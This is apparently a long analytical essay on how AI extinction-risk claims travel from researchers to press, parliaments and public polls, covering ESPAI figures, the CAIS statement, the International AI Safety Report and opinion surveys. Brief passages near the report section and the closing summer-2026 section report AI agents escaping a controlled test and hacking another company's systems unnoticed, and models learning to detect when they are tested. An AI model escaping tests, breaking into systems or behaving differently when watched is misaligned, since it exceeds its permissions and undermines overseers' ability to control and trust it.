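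This kind of stubbornness also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. Few had abandoned their original theory, though about 34% reported some change in belief. Another 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### An evening at Harvard

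People who haven't already taken a side may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

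*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed anonymous polls both before and after the event. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. The mean answer rose modestly, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one.

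People new to the subject raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. One would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves were persuasive, since people who knew the subject well had probably already heard them.

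The pattern could also have arisen because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot and changed their answer might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand. Asking before the event would have avoided this problem.

The poll had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people were responding to the arguments or to the speaker's manner, the mood of the room or a wish to please. Confidence also rose, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident of false claims. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. The same talk might have less effect on people who would never have come, or it might have more, since their views could shift further. In this audience, 93% already agreed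 before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics worry less about whether the arguments persuade people than about whether headlines about extinction take attention away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

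*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts from present harms. The argument holds only if hype has grown, the talk caused the growth, and the growth led people to neglect present harms. The second step looks doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. The third is not obvious either, since greater interest in AI might bring greater scrutiny. The argument is stronger when technology executives use their prominence to resist regulation and promote self-regulation, which could well distract from present harms. Even then, a critic would have to show that the executives owe their prominence to talk of extinction.

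Experiments can test the part of the claim that concerns individual readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

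The existential headlines raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of a quarter of a point would result if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest gave the same rating as before.

Ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. One result pointed towards distraction, as readers of the existential headlines in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and in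 the larger third experiment such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These results are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence on whether the risks compete for attention, because a reader can give both risks nine out of ten. Rankings would be a stricter test, since one item can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two experiments, but their main analysis uses ratings.

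Governments and funders have limited money, staff and parliamentary time, so they can't make every issue a high priority. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test this, researchers would have to track budgets and legislation rather than rely on experiments with headlines.

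Some campaigners complain of nearly the opposite, that talk of extinction doesn't hold people's attention at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has failed to produce sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and say that a message test with 1,063 respondents supports this approach. They work for advocacy, policy and communications organisations, so they know the problem well but have a professional stake in the answer. Their argument is compatible with the headline experiments, because a reader may raise her estimate of the danger by a quarter of a point and still do nothing about it.

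### Telling people what experts think

A campaigner could also skip the arguments and report how many experts are worried. Climate campaigners have done this for years, with the message that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. In experiments, such messages have generally corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree, but have had much less effect on their own beliefs about the climate.

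The method would probably transfer badly to AI, because climate scientists agree on a fact about the present, while AI researchers give widely different probabilities for an event that may never happen. A campaigner could truthfully report either that about half of ESPAI respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, or that few researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. These messages would push the public in different directions, and an experiment on one would reveal little about the effect of the other.

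A message about expert opinion relies on people's trust in experts and gives them no argument to assess. If it raised concern, that would show that people defer to researchers, and their concern could fall just as easily after a survey with a lower median risk estimate. People who had followed the argument could also base their view on its reasoning.

### How long the effects last

The largest measured shifts, 10 to 12 points, came from people with little or moderate familiarity with AI risk who had chosen to attend an event about it. They answered as soon as the event ended. Field also measured opinions in a single sitting. Gates waited months but relied on people's own judgement of whether their opinions had changed. None of these studies shows how much of a shift lasts once people return to their usual colleagues and news.

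ESPAI could provide a much better test, because AI Impacts already gives randomly chosen respondents different versions of its questions. It could show half of them a two-page argument, ask everyone for the same probability, and ask again six months later. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 47% to 52% in the share who answer at least 10%, the survey would need about 3,140 researchers to answer both times. The largest round so far had 2,778 respondents.

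## How academic claims reach the press and governments

Ministers and newspaper readers tend to hear the argument about advanced AI risk through a percentage from a survey, a warning from a famous scientist or a summary in an official report, and rarely through a research paper. Journalists and politicians pass on all three, often without the caveats.

### From questionnaire to speech

ESPAI has attracted attention since its first round in 2016. According to AI Impacts, the paper on that round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. The figure that politicians still quote comes from the 2022 round.

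AI Impacts' original results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), reports a response rate of 17%. It also reports that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, while 25% saw no chance at all. Asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, respondents gave a median probability of 5% from AI advances in general and 10% from failure to control AI. These medians were the same in 2023.

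Grace (2022) announced these figures in a short post, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, but the response rate appeared only on a linked page. She called it weird that the narrower question had the higher median, and suggested that the difference might be due to who happened to get which question. The post lists 52 pages that linked to it, but about two thirds of them are copies of three Vox articles. This resembles the amplification that Greenberg found in medical citations. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the survey up to May 2023. Nine are journalism or opinion pieces, five of them in the New York Times.

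One of those five, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), did a lot to make the figure memorable. Harari, Harris and Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They said that half of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had given at least that chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. But AI Impacts had surveyed conference authors, many of whom work at universities. "Half" is also right only for the question about failing to control AI, which AI Impacts asked only a fraction of the respondents.

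Harris and Raskin also gave a talk on the subject, which BroBible, a men's entertainment site, covered that spring under the headline "Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct". The headline leaves out the threshold of a 10% chance of extinction, so a researcher who thinks extinction is barely possible counts the same as one who expects it.

In January 2026, Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance that artificial superintelligence could cause an outcome as bad as extinction (Hansard, 2026). The survey had asked about "future AI advances" and about machines that outperform human workers, which need not be superintelligent. AI Impacts had published a larger round of the survey two years before the speech.

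| | At least 10% | Response rate | Median of 5% on one wording | A quarter said 0% | Disempowerment counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, results page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grace, announcement | Yes | Linked page only | Yes | Yes | In a footnote |
| Harari and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | In brackets |
| BroBible, headline | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lord Strasburger, in Hansard | Yes | No | No | No | Only as "as bad as" extinction |

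When press reports drop qualifications, a result can sound less alarming as well as more. After AI Impacts published the 2023 round in January 2024, IFLScience reported that researchers' mean estimate was 5%, but that was the median, and the mean was 16.2%. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* said that a majority thought the chance was 5%, when about 58% had said 5% or more. Even Vox, which covered the disagreement among researchers at some length, wrote that those above the 2016 median of 5% considered extinction "overwhelmingly likely", though that group would include anyone who answered 6%. AI Impacts had already tried to prevent such mistakes by explaining in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the median is the answer of the researcher in the middle.

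Press coverage can keep a survey's qualifications. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the 2024 round, told Hungarian readers that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, that the answers were judgements rather than measured frequencies, and that the sample didn't represent the whole industry. It had space for these details because the survey was its subject, while Harari and colleagues and Lord Strasburger were making other arguments and needed only one striking sentence about it.

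### Whether to quote a probability at all

Some researchers object to the survey itself as well as to the headlines. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. A researcher who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing disaster if they do, would answer 5% to a question with that assumption, even though their overall estimate of disaster from such machines is 2.5%. However, the direct questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and their median answers were no lower.

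Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey but later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. The version that named a mechanism, failure to control AI, received higher estimates. This only partly answers his complaint, and it supports Dietterich's suspicion that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She has a point about the headlines, since "AI researchers" ought to include people who study AI's social effects.

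Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers think the risk is real, without displacing work on other harms. Later, defending the methods, she pointed out that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. She also conceded that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary of what respondents had in mind.

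The argument returned in September 2026, after an Anthropic safety researcher publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of aviation records, while there is no record of AI-caused extinctions. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no evidence or models that make their guesses about this risk better than anyone else's. She thinks averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. But she changes the researcher's "next decade" to "by 2030", which shows that critics can also drop qualifications when they repeat a claim.

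Her comparison with aviation shows the flaw in the Times essay's aeroplane analogy. An engineer's 10% estimate would presumably come from stress tests and crash data, and readers give the same authority to an AI risk estimate that has no such evidence behind it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly points out that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while to other people it sounds like a safety alarm.

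Defenders of the numbers mostly accept that the numbers are unreliable. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, says the best answer to whether AI will kill everyone is that nobody knows. It recommends the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as the best available attempt at an estimate, because the institute asks specific questions and later checks the answers. Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing, since they can't decide to rush or regulate a technology without assuming something about its dangers.

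Shendruk is right that one person's probability of doom isn't a statistic, but the share of researchers who gave at least 10% is, because AI Impacts counted the answers. That share measures opinion among those who replied, and a journalist can report it that way without implying that anyone has measured the danger. Her objection also applies to people who say the risk is negligible, since they have no record of past cases to rely on either.

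### What language models answer

People can now ask an AI system how likely AI is to cause human extinction or disempowerment. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent ESPAI's general question on this, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access.

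| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how closely the models agree, because Kauk averaged five answers per model, while each researcher answered once. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single answers would probably have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. Asked to choose the most likely of four causes, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers.

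Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls, and choices their developers made in later training. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. But a model repeating the 2023 result for this question would have answered 5%, and AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 median of 10% until September 2026, while half of the models came out before 5 March. Ten per cent is also the number in the most quoted sentence about the 2022 survey and the lower end of Geoffrey Hinton's well-known estimate, so the models may have picked it up from press coverage rather than from the research itself. That is a guess, and a tendency to choose moderate round numbers would also explain the answers.

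Repetition of published estimates doesn't fully explain the models' answers, since the typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More capable models may have absorbed more of the debate, or they may reason about it differently. Developers could find out by training a model on text that leaves out the published estimates and asking it the same question.

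The study used one English prompt that required a number, so it doesn't show how often models give the figure unprompted in ordinary conversation. It does suggest what answer people will usually get if they ask for a probability. Someone who gets answers near 10% from three chatbots could easily take this as independent confirmation, though the systems may have learned from the same articles. They would also be unlikely to learn that researchers' answers range from zero to above 70%.

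### Scientists outside and inside their field

In 2014 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers on Twitter. Hawking was an authority on physics and Musk was known for cars and rockets, but journalists and policymakers treated both as people to consult on AI. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos, who studied such warnings by prestigious commentators from 2014 to 2018, calls this "expanding expertise" (*Exploring Expanding Expertise*, 2019).

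The prestige models in an earlier section describe ideas that spread from leading computer science departments. Hawking and Musk instead took the idea of advanced AI risk from a philosophy book to the front pages, without the approval of most AI researchers. This made the idea easy to dismiss, because a critic could say that the people frightened of AI were not the people building it. Public statements can't show what officials would have done if Hawking had kept quiet.

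Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio developed much of the deep learning behind current AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, according to Common Dreams. He had believed that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but said he no longer did. Bengio had expected such AI in "decades or centuries", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but came to think it might take only a few years.

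Both men give the speed of progress as a reason for raising their estimates of the danger, so the change looks like a response to evidence about AI systems. Their knowledge is most relevant to that part of the argument. It is less relevant to whether governments would react in time or how a machine might kill everyone, and neither man has a tested record as a forecaster. Still, it is uncomfortable to raise such an estimate when the danger comes partly from your own life's work.

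Within weeks, politicians were citing the warnings. In a Lords debate in July 2023, recorded in Hansard's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a peer cited the two "godfathers of AI" as predicting that systems able to disempower humanity might be possible within five to 20 years. LeCun, who shares their Turing Award, draws the opposite conclusion, so politicians can cite a winner of the award for either view. In the January 2026 debate, Lord Tarassenko reminded peers that LeCun thinks superintelligence is a long way off and won't come from language models.

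Some press reports of Hinton's estimate also leave out its time limit. Common Dreams reports a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, while Axios gives the same range with no time limit. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". If the danger were the same every year, 10–20% over thirty years would mean only about 3–7% over the first ten, so the newer figure is considerably more pessimistic. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) note in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* that there is no consensus on whether or how the outcome he describes might happen.

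NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* set Hinton's 10% estimate beside a 10% estimate from the Delphi study described earlier, in which the death of about one person in 8,000 could be enough to count as a catastrophe. NDTV does say that the Delphi estimate is the less alarming one, but a reader who skims will see experts agreeing on 10%.

### One sentence with many names

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety combined academic and commercial authority in a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

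Papers had made the case for years, but each premise in their arguments gave readers something to reject. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called only for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no supporting argument, probability, date, mechanism or policy proposal. People could therefore sign it whether they feared misuse by terrorists or machines with goals of their own, and whether they thought the chance was 1% or 50%. The comparison also gave officials a familiar category for the risk, since governments already have people who work on pandemics and nuclear war.

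The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk was short enough for journalists to print in full, and it had no qualifications for them to cut, as they had done with the figure from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In the same speech she proposed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

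Bareis and colleagues cite her speech as one sign that talk of existential risk already influences policy. The speech shows that the statement had reached the top of the European Union. It is weaker evidence of an effect on law, because the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act two years before the statement existed.

The only detail that speakers lose is the statement's date. In a January 2026 debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Goldsmith said that hundreds of experts had "recently" signed the statement, more than two and a half years after they had. Another peer in the same debate quoted it and then cited the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity. Citing the two together makes it seem that hundreds of experts support the estimate, although the signatories endorsed no number.

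The company names brought publicity and suspicion. Roose's headline credited "industry leaders", not scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the cynical explanation that large AI companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee on communications, had already warned in July 2023 that "scaremongering about the future" could distract from present risks, and remarked on how convenient it was for technology companies that so few people understood the subject (Hansard, 2023). The suspicion fits a chief executive better than it fits Hinton, who had left his company, or the many professors who signed.

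In that debate, Lord Ravensdale applied the economist Martin Weitzman's reasoning about climate change to superintelligence, while complaining of "much hyperbole" about AI. Weitzman had argued for spending heavily on climate change because of its worst possible outcomes, even if they are unlikely. This kind of argument doesn't depend on who has signed a public statement, but it is harder to fit into a headline.

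### The official synthesis

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to commission what became the International AI Safety Report. The group that produces it is close to the body von der Leyen wanted. Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

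The AI report's writers have the final say over its text, whereas government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow and produces cautious wording, but a government can't easily disown what its delegates accepted. Ministers can ignore the AI report more easily, though they also had less chance to soften it.

The report gives officials with little time an overview that no single paper provides. It sorts thousands of studies by type of risk and, for each type, sets out what researchers know, what has changed since the last edition and where evidence is missing. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The report recommends no particular policy, and a minister can accept its description of the dilemma without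 choosing a side.

The International AI Safety Report sets out disagreements among experts. Its 2026 edition says they differ widely on how likely loss of control is. Some find the scenarios implausible, some think them likely, and others think them unlikely but serious enough to need attention. According to the report, current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to escape control. It also says that models have become better at telling when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted something like this from theory, and officials could now read about it as an experimental finding.

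The phrase "some experts" is safe but not very informative, because it could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. An official who wants to know which has to go back to surveys such as ESPAI, despite those surveys' problems. An annual report also goes out of date quickly. Five months after the 2026 edition appeared, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

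The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, keeps the cautious wording of academic claims. It writes that "some experts argue" future systems could evade human control, and calls the pathways to that outcome theoretical. Peers can still find stronger claims in opinion pieces.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

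The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Good, so the vocabulary at least has an academic origin, though the decision to print it may not have come from academic work. The mention of models already escaping constraints is consistent with a reaction to that summer's incidents, and the party has its own reasons to stress control over a powerful technology. The essay is evidence that the idea has reached official Chinese discussion, but not of how it got there.

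### A minority amplified, or a common worry

Critics think these channels give a small group far too much influence. Bareis and colleagues cite California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, and Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI models. They also cite Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investor Marc Andreessen, which they say helped bring existential risk into the centre of American policymaking. This evidence is odd, because Andreessen is among the best-known opponents of regulating AI on those grounds.

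Their case is stronger where the same people appear in several places. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report, gave evidence to Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 and is cited as an authority in Lords debates. This isn't improper, since governments want the best-known scientist available. But an official who meets the warning in a statement, a report and a hearing may think it comes from three independent sources when it comes mostly from one.

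Sandle describes unease about the pace of AI as no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. How common concern is among researchers depends on what counts as concern. About half of ESPAI's 2024 respondents put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, and Portfolio reports that 26% put it at 25% or more. Far fewer think disaster is more likely than not. In 2022, only 9% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 50% or more, though that was up from 3% in 2016. Few researchers name extinction as their main worry.

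Politicians can accurately say that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but only a minority of researchers expect catastrophe or think about little else. The channels through which academic claims reach the press and governments tend to obscure this difference, because the people with the highest estimates of the risk have the most reason to write essays, organise statements and brief politicians. Lord Hunt, who opened the January 2026 debate, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support.

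However, governments that hear these warnings don't always do what their proponents want. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego repeated the Anthropic researcher's "more than ten-percent" to Senate leaders, but asked only for a select committee. In Lord Hunt's debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, peers heard the survey figure, Hinton's warning and Lord Tarassenko's doubts, and the government rejected the moratorium. Hersey (2026) reports in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that the minister argued Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI.

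## What the public thinks, and what moves it

In April 2023, 46% of American adults told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and three years later 45% did. Over the same period, the share of papers on safety at the main machine learning conferences rose from 1.5% to 8.3%, and Hinton's and Bengio's warnings reached the House of Lords. Growth in research on AI's dangers evidently doesn't raise public worry. Finding out what does is harder, partly because pollsters ask such different questions.

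### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run trends, points out that comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys are snapshots. Measuring change requires asking similar samples the same question repeatedly. The best series on extinction starts with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), in which YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November and has asked it several times since.

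| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 19% |
| November 2023 | 43% | 18% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Not reported |
| March 2025 | 37% | Not reported |
| June 2025 | 43% | 16% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 18% |

The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs, a site for marketers, and the later ones from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). The recent polls had about 1,100 respondents each and a margin of error of about four points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference of more than about 5.7 points (√(4² + 4²)) between two such polls. The rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds that threshold. The longer movement, down to 36% and back up to 45%, easily exceeds it.

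Whether people say they are "concerned" depends on both how likely they think something is and how much they would mind it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it. The series is therefore better for tracking changes in concern than for estimating how many people expect a catastrophe.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the arrival of ChatGPT. The overall share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, but concern has moved sharply in opposite directions among younger and older adults. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

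Gallup (2026) also finds that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the biggest increase in any age group.

Concern about AI has also begun to divide along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in 2023 were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Some of the increase among liberals could reflect a shift in who identifies as liberal. Americans may also be taking cues from politicians. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, which gives liberals who distrust him a new reason to worry and conservatives who trust him a reason not to. The research literature was equally available to both groups, so access to it probably doesn't explain the divergence.

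The split may be recent. Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study of American attitudes found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. But its measure covered sixteen worries, so it could have missed a gap in concern about extinction alone.

### Why the levels differ so much

Five polls taken within a year of one another asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity, and their headline figures range from 27% to 73%. The polls are YouGov's spring poll, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Yahoo poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and a Politico poll described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

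| What the pollster asked, in short | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, May–June 2026, registered voters | 27% likely |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% concerned |
| Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Politico, September 2026 | 63% moderate or higher |
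| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% concerned |

Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with because it asks only whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. In a YouGov poll, 75% of Britons said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Agreement is almost thirty points lower when the question says "will end" instead of "could threaten".

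In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That is four points lower than the share concerned about AI doing so, but since AI is a technology, consistent answers would make it at least as high. The gap is within the margin of error, so it may just be noise, though ESPAI's respondents were inconsistent in a similar way about losing control of AI.

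Besides the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 63% of respondents to the Yahoo poll thought it likely to become too advanced for people to control. Yet Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same 1,770 adults thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a system could escape human control without being more intelligent than people. But I suspect most of these respondents hadn't reasoned this way, and that people often used "somewhat likely" to mean something closer to "I can imagine it".

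Politico's poll came eleven months after Yahoo's, but comparing the two does not show whether fear of AI grew, because the result depends on whether people who called the risk "moderate" are counted. The firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together these groups make up 63%, ten points more than Yahoo's 53%, but without the "moderate" group the total is 37%, sixteen points less than Yahoo's.

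Neither change is real, because the two questions separate people at different levels of perceived risk. Ingrid, the invented researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, would probably tell Yahoo that it was not very likely and tell Politico that the risk was moderate. She would be counted in the 63% but not the 53%, without having changed her mind. The polls also used different firms and different samples, and Politico's ran during a week of headlines about extinction.

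Newspapers had trouble reporting even a single poll accurately. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters rated the risk as moderate. That seems to be the share who rated it moderate *or higher*, since Blaze Media gives 29% for "moderate" alone.

### Agreeing when asked, and caring unasked

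The Argument's poll is unusual in measuring both how likely people think extinction from AI is and whether the same people consider AI a top issue. Of its 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Another way of dividing the 27% shows that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both.

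So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with 5 or 6% of everybody else (4 out of 73). These figures are too small and too rounded to distinguish the two groups. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats AI as a leading political issue, and most of those who rank it highly must have other reasons.

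Including AI in a list of threats also seems to remind people of it. In 2023, YouGov asked Britons to choose the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, and 17% chose AI or robots, far behind nuclear war on 55%. When Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation close to effective altruism, asked Britons to name three causes without a list, an estimated 9% named AI, while climate change led with 58%. The list may not explain the whole difference, because the surveys also differed in date and in the period they asked about.

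YouGov's British question listing possible causes of human extinction is one of the few ranking questions with a trend, and AI gained ten points on it between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 results appeared shortly after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, so this may be the most likely case of experts influencing public opinion, but ChatGPT also launched between the two polls. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime hardly changed, staying around 10%.

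Extinction also ranks low among Americans' concerns about AI itself. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, and 45% about AI replacing jobs. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race.

### July to September 2026

The summer of 2026 was close to a natural test of how warnings affect opinion. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems without either company noticing at first. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a public warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%.

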